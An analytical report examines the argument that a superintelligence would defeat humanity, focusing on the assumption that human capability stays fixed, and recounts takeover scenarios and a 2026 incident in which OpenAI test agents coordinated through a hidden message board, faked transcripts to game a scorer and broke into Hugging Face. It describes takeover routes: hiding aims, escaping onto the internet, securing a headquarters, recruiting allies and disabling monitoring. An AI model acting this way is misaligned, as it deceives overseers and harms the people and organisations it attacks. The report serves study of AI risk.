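# The argument that a superintelligence would defeat ordinary humans, and its assumption that human capability stays fixed

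## What the argument says

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, by force or otherwise. Writers on the subject usually mean a takeover by a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task that matters. They call an AI *misaligned* when it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the risk of takeover as the risk that advanced AI might be both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

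The usual case for thinking that such an AI could overpower humanity is short. Take a superhuman AI, set it beside people as they are now, and ask who would win. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will come to far exceed human ability.
2. Some AI of this kind will have goals that conflict with ours.
3. The humans who oppose it will be much as humans are now.
4. In a conflict between two sides, a far more capable side wins.
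5. So the AI wins.

Much has been written about premises 1 and 2. In a review article for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini set out two influential arguments for them. The first is that advanced AI systems, under certain assumptions, are likely to seek power in pursuit of their goals. The second is that human-level AI will unlock rapid progress towards far more capable systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, considers such a system very likely to be goal-directed. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if there is no aggressive policy response soon, an estimate that covers all the premises together. Critics dispute premises 1 and 2, but this report grants them for the sake of argument and examines premises 3 and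 4.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, though that premise is easy to leave unstated. Under premise 1, some future AI is far more capable than the humans we know. Premise 4 concerns the gap between that AI and whoever opposes it at the time. If people have become much harder to beat by then, an AI far more capable than the humans of 2026 might be only slightly more capable than its actual opponents. Premise 3, which we can call the fixed-capability assumption, rules this out. It need not be exactly true for the argument to work, as long as any human improvement is small compared with the AI's.

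Premise 4 also moves from capability, which is what an agent can do at a task, to power, which is how far the agent can change its environment. Power depends on tools, resources and access as well as capability.

### Where the argument came from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the first premise. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such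 a machine early, and he did not mean the argument as a prediction of human defeat. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave Good's passage a darker reading. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted the passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

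Vinge also asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. While the prisoner did three years of thinking, the masters would do about a minute and a half. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He called a human-like but faster mind weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would also differ in quality. He suggested, by comparison, that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy life might still never arrive at a human insight.

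Vinge's 1993 version of the argument did not assume that human capability stays fixed, though later retellings tend to leave this out. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Two involved enhancing people, either through computer interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman or through biological improvement of the human intellect. A third involved large computer networks together with their users. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. One of his proposals was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

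The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known academic version of the argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he attributed our species' dominance to its cleverer brains and inferred that our fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. He allowed humans one advantage, that "we get to make the first move". This helps before any conflict, while people can still choose the AI's starting conditions, but no longer helps once they have released a misaligned superintelligence.

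The most prominent recent version is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Soares, its president. The publisher's description says of the expected conflict, "The contest wouldn't even be close." The book's central chapters follow the premises fairly closely. According to *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page in its online supplement, chapter 3 argues that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, chapter 4 that no human would have intended those ends, and chapter 5 that the machines would do better by taking resources that people need to survive. Chapter 6, titled "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*), covers the fight itself.

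Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the argument holds for AIs weaker than a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) recounts the book's illustrative story, in which even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us. It could copy itself more or less instantly, while a human adult takes about twenty years to produce, and all the copies would work towards one goal, think faster than people and never need a break. Bostrom lists similar advantages, and puts the speed of an artificial neuron at up to a million times that of a biological one. If this is right, the AI's lead in premise 1 is far larger than premise 4 requires, and a moderate improvement in human capability would not prevent our defeat.

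In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two terms that the book mostly uses interchangeably. A *superhuman* AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though perhaps only mildly. A *superintelligent* AI vastly outstrips human intelligence, and they assume that neither individuals nor "real-world groups of humans" can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. They refer the reader to chapter 6 for the reasons, so they don't rely on the definition alone. But a reader who adopts the second definition has already assumed that humanity could not beat a superintelligence. The definition at the head of this section covers only performance at cognitive tasks, so it leaves the outcome of a conflict open.

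### The ladder of species

Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from ranking species by capability, with AI as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. The ranking makes an abstract claim familiar, because everyone has seen that other animals' greater strength and sharper teeth and claws have not helped them. Oxford University Press, in its text for Bostrom's book, says that if machine brains surpass ours as ours surpass those of other animals, the machines could become as powerful relative to us as we are to the animals.

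The comparison also implies that a superintelligence could harm humanity without malice, while pursuing a goal to which humans were irrelevant. AI Frontiers notes in its account of the 2025 book that most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land for something else. The physical difference behind such a large gap in outcomes may be small. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human brains seem broadly similar to those of chimpanzees, only three to four times larger.

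But this evidence for premise 4 is a single case in which several things changed together. According to the publisher's own text, human brains made us powerful by developing technologies and complex social organisation, and critics ask how much of that power came from brains alone.

The ladder also has premise 3 built into it. Gorillas were no better at resisting humans at the end of our rise than at the beginning. They could not have been, because, as Vinge observed, animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. It is fair to model a gorilla as an opponent that cannot change during the contest. Premise 3 assumes that this model also fits a human society that is watching AI improve from month to month. Gorillas also did not design us, which is the point of Bostrom's remark about the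 first move.

### The chess engine

The second comparison responds to the objection that there is no reason to believe the AI would win if nobody can describe how. Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat any human, and we can be sure of this without knowing any of the moves it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence. They call predicting the details of its strategy a "hard call" and predicting its victory an "easy call".

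Yudkowsky had worked out the reasoning long before the book, in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player who tries to guess either man's next move can only guess the best move he sees himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player instead affects his forecast of the final position, which he expects to be a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a passenger riding to the airport in a strange city cannot predict any of the driver's turns but can predict with confidence where the car will end up.

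A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sharpens the point. You are playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and before each of its moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is. You then play RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect very different results. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects get worse, whereas the same surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing who will win therefore takes more than knowing how likely each move is.

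That seems right, and it means we don't need a detailed account of how the AI would win to take the risk seriously. But we still need grounds for predicting that it would win. We predict that Kasparov will win because we know what he is trying to do and he has beaten nearly everyone he has played. A reader's comment under *Belief in Intelligence* emphasises the second reason, that we predict he will win because his record shows he can. No AI has a record against a civilisation. The chess comparison shows how premise 4 could be true even if we can't predict the moves, but it doesn't show whether premise 4 is true.

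There is also the matter of the starting position. Both players begin a game of chess with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program, proved itself only in such symmetric conditions. The post gives it a rating of about 3500 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength, and values a pawn at about 200 points. The scale converts a difference in ratings into an expected score for the weaker player:

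expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400))

For a top human rated about 2850, the difference is 650 points and the expected score is roughly 2 per cent. At 200 points a pawn, that difference is worth a little over three pawns, or about one knight. This is rough arithmetic, and the rate may not hold over so wide a range, but it shows that extra material can offset a lead in skill. Chess players have long used this fact to make uneven games interesting. As the blogger titotal explains in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the stronger player gives "odds" by starting with some pieces missing. An AI that begins with few resources, against a side that holds nearly all of them, is in a similar position to the player giving odds.

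Those who find the comparison convincing reply that the real world is far richer than a chessboard and offers more room for moves the weaker side has never considered. According to Arbital, a smarter player should be predictable only in extremely simple, closed domains, where we may already know the best play. Supporters also argue that the AI doesn't have to be good at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chess positions that Stockfish misjudges even after a long search, but notes that Stockfish still easily beats human players.

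### Four meanings of "humans"

AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, by the forum post's count. A program that people call superhuman can be beaten, then, by an opponent who is not an ordinary human, and the takeover argument depends just as heavily on who the opponent is. "Humans" may mean any of these:

- one person, working alone;
- an organisation, such as a company, an army or a government agency;
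- today's civilisation, with all its people, institutions, machines and weapons;
- civilisation at the time of the conflict, with whatever tools, defences and weaknesses it has by then.

Statements of the argument vary in what they compare a superintelligence with. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with "the best human brains in practically every field", which means with individuals. The ladder of species compares whole species. A takeover would pit the AI against civilisation as it exists at the time of the conflict, which nobody can observe yet.

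Suppose an AI can imitate any voice perfectly and tries to take a million dollars from a company. If a single clerk controls the account, the AI telephones in the director's voice and the clerk pays. If the company requires two signatures and a call back to a number on file, imitating the director's voice is not enough to get the money. Organisations often owe their strength to this sort of preparation. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, gives the example of a shop that has someone on hand to stop a thief from taking chewing gum. The shop responds no slower than a person protecting their own gum, but it solves no new problem at that moment because it worked out what to do beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

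If the AI got past the company today, it would still have to keep the money, and banks could freeze the transfer and the police could trace it. By the time of the conflict, civilisation could be better or worse placed to stop the AI, so the outcome could change even if the AI's skill did not. Banks may by then run AI systems that recognise a synthetic voice at once. Or the company may have replaced its payment clerks with software agents that the AI can subvert without making a call.

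A superintelligence would have more than one method available, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to get past the signatures, the banks and the police together. They have also considered human opponents more capable than people today. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they answer "No". They favour enhancing human intelligence, but they expect AI to improve so much faster that even enhanced people would be no match for it. On their view, premise 3 could be false and the AI would still win, because humans would not have improved enough in time.

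## The sci-fi and non-sci-fi versions

How far people would have to improve to stay safe depends on how the AI is supposed to win, and accounts of this fall roughly into two groups. In the sci-fi version, the AI wins with technology that does not exist yet, such as nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule). This requires an AI far more capable than any human, but it can start with few resources. In the non-sci-fi version, the AI wins by known means: numbers, speed, money, hacking and persuasion. An AI about as able as a good professional is sufficient for this, as long as there are enough copies of it. Some of the best-known stories switch from one version to the other partway through.

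### Winning with new technology

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the most systematic sci-fi version. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
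- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support;
- hacking, for stealing hardware and money, and again for escaping;
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

Under Bostrom's definition, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. To have the hacking superpower, an AI would have to outdo all the world's hackers and defenders together, along with their software, rather than just hack better than any one human. The threshold is therefore not a fixed human level, and it rises if banks and governments acquire good AI of their own.

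Bostrom treats intelligence amplification as the way to gain the other five superpowers. In the group's discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader pointed out that an AI could also start with superhuman powers of manipulation and use them to get human researchers to improve it.

The takeover has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own design but still depends on their help. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, is the intelligence explosion that Good expected, and it gives the AI the remaining superpowers. In the third phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, hides its aims, pretends to cooperate, and gathers resources, perhaps after escaping onto the internet. In the last phase, overt implementation, it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom suggests that this phase might begin with a sudden strike that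 uses a secretly developed weapon and leaves people unable to resist. He doesn't ask readers to believe the details, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan.

In Bostrom's scenario, humans make their first move in the first phase, before they know how much depends on it. By the third phase they still have their armies, police and computer security, but they have no AI nearly as capable as their opponent, because the second phase went too fast for any rival project to keep up.

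Yudkowsky had already sketched how an AI might get from intelligence to physical power, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). A mind that thinks a million times faster than ours would find human hands and factories very slow, so he expected it to seek faster tools first. In his sketch, the AI learns to predict how large molecules behave, well enough to design working parts on a computer. It pays or tricks people to get the first parts made. The parts form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions and build a better machine, which then builds an even better one. Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence might take about a week.

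Part of the first step has since happened. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements do. No molecular factory followed, though predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing new machinery. DeepMind published the program the next year, and biologists all over the world began using it. In Yudkowsky's sketch, by contrast, only the AI has the new science, and people contribute only the laboratory work it tricks them into doing.

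*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives much more space to how people give the AI what it needs. In its "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain catches its best model, Agent-4, sabotaging research meant to make its successor safe. An oversight committee narrowly votes to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals rather than the company's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government, and both let it direct the building of robot factories. China's AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs strike a bargain, which the public takes for a peace treaty, and build a joint successor. In 2030, once the robot economy can run without people, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

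The people in this story start with two superpowers' armed forces and an older model that helps them monitor the newer one. But every AI powerful enough to affect the outcome ends up against them, and the story gives them little protection from the science the AIs have produced by then. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has objected to this weak defense.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in the 2025 book about a company called Galvanic, which leaves its new model, Sable, working on hard mathematics overnight on a huge number of chips. Sable reasons partly in a form that its makers can't read, and it concludes that it would get more of what it wants outside their control. Sable is not yet superintelligent. It copies itself onto other computers, steals and earns money, and manipulates or hires people who mostly don't know whom they are working for. Later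 it spreads an engineered disease. The survivors need AI for treatments and labour, so they give it more computers. Sable becomes superintelligent only after this, and it then acquires the sort of technology Yudkowsky sketched in 2008. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to predict the details, just as they don't claim to predict the chess engine's moves.

In the middle of the story, while the outcome is still open, Sable uses mostly known methods. This part of the story also depends on nobody having an AI that can recognise what Sable is doing and be trusted to tell them.

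### Thinking time and waiting time

A common objection to these stories is that intelligence is not omnipotence. An AI can't deduce the whole of biology from what is already on the internet. It has to run experiments, and cells grow at their own pace. Somebody has to pour the concrete for its factories. Suppose that a project needs a certain amount of thinking and a certain amount of waiting for things to happen in the physical world. If the AI thinks *s* times faster than people, then

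total time = thinking time / *s* + waiting time

Suppose a project would take people ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting. An AI that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about two minutes, but the project would still take six years.

Calculation can't always replace the experiment either. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses the example of a pinball machine. Any error in measuring the ball's starting position grows with every bounce, and after about a dozen bounces even an error the size of an atom makes the path unpredictable. More intelligence would not help, because nobody can measure the starting position precisely enough.

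People who expect the AI to win reply that it could do so with far less than omnipotence. The six years could be shortened, because a better scientist picks better experiments and needs fewer of them, and an AI with money could run many at once in existing laboratories. It also wouldn't need any exotic invention, since pathogens and nuclear weapons already exist. Throughout the history of life, species have driven others extinct without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than them.

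I find this reply persuasive about great harm, but less so about takeover. Chips, power stations and repairs depend on millions of human workers, so an AI that killed them too early would soon stop running. It would first need an industry that works without people, as it has in *AI 2027*, and that would take time to build. Even if construction takes years, as critics say, the AI might still win, but it would have to stay hidden or be tolerated throughout. People can also study, build and prepare during that time, so the longer it takes, the less safe it is to assume that they will be no more capable by the end.

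### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that an AI takeover needs neither nanotechnology nor superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he summarises Bostrom's superpowers, then sets them aside and assumes an AI that can do roughly what a human can do when working remotely from a computer. He compares a large number of such AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

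To estimate how large the population would be, Karnofsky uses a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated the computing power that such an AI would need partly from comparisons with the brain. Training an AI takes vastly more computing than running it for a moment. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for the training and 10^14 operations per second for running one copy:

10^30 operations / 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

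The computing power used to create the first human-level AI could therefore run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. He puts that at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. Hardware that needed a year can run about 317 million, while hardware that did the same training in three months is four times as powerful and can run well over a billion. The computing power each copy needs matters just as much. Karnofsky's figure for this is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure the one-year hardware could run only about 32 million copies. He notes that her central assumptions together would give a higher total than his, because they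 also make the training run larger. His estimate is perhaps accurate to within a factor of ten, which is enough for his purpose.

From there the argument goes as follows:

1. The company that owns the AI runs hundreds of millions of copies, because they are profitable. They earn money to rent more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.
2. AI spreads through the economy, and perhaps into vehicles, robots and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well and wait for an opportunity.
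3. Some of them secure a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that people can't easily shut down. They might recruit human allies by deception, threats or honest promises, and have the allies rent the property. They might instead take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work.
4. The headquarters grows. It makes money, builds equipment and becomes costly to attack, while its purpose stays ambiguous enough for governments to hesitate.
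5. When it is strong enough, AIs elsewhere join in. People can switch off those that they catch, but they get little use out of the rest.

Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, the world would be full of computers with nothing comparable running on them, which he describes using the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could copy itself onto rented or stolen machines and would meet little competition.

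The argument depends most on coordination. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that AI systems, for whatever reason, "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", but he says little about how they would coordinate beyond suggesting that they could email one another. In a reader discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter doubted that copies of an AI would cooperate at all, since two copies of the chess engine Stockfish play against each other as hard as they would against anyone else, and identical twins are separate people with their own interests.

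The same supposition determines what help people have. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would own AI, so no single actor could bring down civilisation. He answers that this doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from ours and are willing to work together. In his scenario, the cooperating AIs include most of those that people turn to for help. This leaves several billion people with their existing machines and hardly any loyal AI. But the calculation that gives the AI side 300 million copies applies to whoever controls the hardware, so the copies could also work for people. If only a tenth of them stayed loyal, people would have some 30 million expert assistants, a hundred times the staff of Google, to look for intruders and read suspicious contracts. It is hard to say whether the attack would then fail, and the calculation can't settle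 it because the outcome depends on how the copies divide between the two sides.

### The conquistadors

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs come to rival humanity in number. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force with a modest advantage can be enough to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in less than a decade, often against opponents who also had gunpowder.

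Technology helped all three conquerors. Disease devastated the peoples of the Americas but did little to help Afonso. Kokotajlo thinks experience and diplomacy also mattered a good deal. The invaders knew how earlier conquests had gone and exploited quarrels among the people they met. Most of those who fought on Cortés's side were indigenous enemies of the Aztecs. An AI could recruit human allies in the same way, and Kokotajlo concludes that it might take over long before it was more capable than humanity as a whole.

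A commenter on Astral Codex Ten cited the same three men as proof of what extraordinary wit and daring can do. Another suspected survivorship bias, arguing that perhaps a thousand people of similar ability are alive at any time, and that luck makes one of them the ruler of a country once every few centuries. The first commenter agreed that luck matters when a conqueror is hardly smarter than his neighbours, and said that the conquerors had an advantage because their opponents had prepared for a different sort of war. The cases show that a takeover by a small force is possible, but to learn how often such attempts succeed, we would also have to count the failures.

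The losing side in these cases had almost no time to change. When Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, his men had learned to use captured Spanish weapons and horses, but by then the Spanish held the capital and could send for more soldiers. In Kokotajlo's comparison, humanity is likewise divided, surprised and unable to get its opponent's tools. The first two conditions seem likely enough, but the third is less certain because AI companies sell access to their systems to nearly anyone who pays.

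### Losing without a fight

Some non-sci-fi versions have no battle. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, because machine learning is good at that. A police force gets better at reducing reported crimes, which is easier than preventing crime. A company gets better at raising its recorded profits, whether or not its customers are better off. As AI does more of society's work, pursuing the measured goals serves the real ones less and less, and people gradually lose the understanding they would need to correct this, all without any AI having planned it.

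In Christiano's second version, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, because such systems often do well in training. They behave well as long as it benefits them. Then a war or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail, others stop behaving well because it no longer benefits them, and the failures spread through a society that can no longer manage without the systems.

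*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, extends the first idea. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do because they have always needed people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that reason weakens. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, since they can fund themselves while neglecting their citizens. The changes also reinforce each other, since owners of an automated economy can pay for laws and media that favour more automation. None of this requires anyone to build a misaligned superintelligence, and each step may look sensible to the people taking it.

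In these accounts, humans hold the legal authority and the weapons, and most of their AI systems follow instructions. But there is never a moment when using these advantages would seem justified, and later people no longer understand enough to use them well. More capable AI assistants may not solve this, because delegating to them is how people lose control.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody had told them to. This is the closest event so far to a test of the non-sci-fi version, because many copies of AI systems, none of them a superintelligence, worked together against a human organisation using known methods.

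According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an internal research model trained to be persistent, did most of the damage. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open internet access.

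OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. One of the three was Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the trouble to tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board there by creating folders whose names were the messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

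Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they mostly held back from using this method. A paper about the test had led them to believe that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them unless they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it and broke into another company in the process.

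The agents cooperated considerably, though often clumsily. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Some recruited others and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but might teach the group something about the scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain faked records, in which an agent appears to run one command while running another, though all the ones investigators found were small tests. This cooperation is evidence against the view that separate copies will behave like two chess programs playing each other. The agents had a common problem, but many also seemed inclined to help their "peers" when they had nothing to gain.

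The break-in began on 10 July, when an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and about 700 took part in total. Most were trying to learn how the scorer worked, but none found a general way to fool it. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

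Hugging Face noticed the attack with AI of its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts and that the pattern among them revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The company closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

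Luck also helped. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they had identified. They do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

OpenAI was slower. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, they took the package store offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after it ended, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files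 the agents had stored elsewhere. It then stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the internal model.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents edited their own tests. In the route to takeover she has in mind, agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, bring later and more capable models into it, disable the monitoring and in time control the development of AI itself. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to establish such an operation within six months. She calls the later stages, in which governments come to depend on the company's systems, plausible but doesn't date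 them.

Cotra presents the "50%" as an impression, not a measurement. The agents' behavior bears directly on three steps in Karnofsky's argument, since large numbers of copies found one another, divided up work and got into systems that people had meant to keep closed to them. But they had no headquarters, and setting one up is the step that would have mattered most for a takeover. They ran on OpenAI's hardware until OpenAI stopped them, and none of the investigators reports a plan to take power over people. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents tampered with transcripts to deceive the automatic scorer, never to deceive humans. Cotra adds that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky and could easily have hidden better if people had been their target. We therefore know little about how they would have done against defenders they were trying to evade.

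The defenders were better equipped than the people in most of the stories. Hugging Face had one AI that raised the alarm and another that it could run on its own machines when the commercial ones refused. OpenAI could switch off every copy of its model, and it says the guardrails on its public products, which were off during the test, would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's tools had already raised alarms in the weeks before the attack, and the people who received them left the agents running or soon restarted the tests.

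## What the comparison holds fixed

The staff of Hugging Face had AI to help them when the agents broke in. In the usual form of the takeover argument, human capability stays fixed, so the humans have no such help. The conclusion depends on the difference in capability between the two sides, but only the AI's capability is allowed to grow. Evidence of AI progress, however fast, therefore can't settle who would win, because it covers only one side.

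Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the *AI 2027* scenario gives its leading AI "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own timeline, in which even the pessimistic ending has cures for cancer and ageing, and a way to upload human minds to computers, by 2029. When the AI attacks in mid-2030, people would have had medicine far beyond ours for at least a year, yet in the scenario they are about as easy to infect as we are. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors and air filters.

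Buterin concedes that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic in today's world on a short timeline. But he objects that the scenario isn't set in today's world, and that its technology transforms nearly everything except defence.

Supporters of the scenario can reply that the cures come from the same AIs that later attack, and that people who receive a cure from a machine need not understand it or be able to make the next one. An AI that planned to use biological weapons would have good reason to share cancer drugs freely and withhold anything that might stop an engineered disease. So people could become much healthier without becoming better able to resist. This reply is coherent, but it replaces the fixed-capability assumption with the assumption that nobody opposing the AI has a strong AI of their own. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic in worlds "where one actor gets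 very far ahead" and nobody else roughly keeps up. But he disagrees that we must end up in such a world, and calls the leading AI's power over everyone else "a knob" that people can still turn. He also thinks defenders could succeed without being able to stop an attack completely, since a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

Four things could change on the human side before a conflict:

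- tools and knowledge, such as new medicines, instruments and factories;
- AI assistance, meaning the AI systems that people can use and trust at the time;
- defences that people have prepared in advance, such as repaired software or a rule that payments need two signatures;
- human ability itself, which enhancement could raise and long reliance on machines could wear away.

These change at different speeds. A new AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, while refitting a country's hospitals takes years and raising a more capable generation takes decades. AI assistance can probably change the most over the few years that most of the stories cover, so a simple model can reasonably start there.

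### A lag instead of a standstill

Suppose that the capability of the most advanced AI doubles every *D* months. The defenders also use AI, but theirs trails by *L* months, so they have today what the attacker had *L* months ago. If the attacker's capability starts at 1, then after *t* months

attacker's capability = 2^(t/D)

defenders' capability = 2^((t − L)/D)

ratio between them = 2^(L/D)

The time *t* cancels out, so the ratio stays constant however long the growth continues. With a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 1.7 for a lag of three months, 2.8 for six months and 8 for a year. If the defenders instead stop improving when the two sides are equal, the ratio is 8 after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has a unit of general capability that could double. But they show how much of the gap can come from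 the assumption about humans, since the AI is the same in both calculations.

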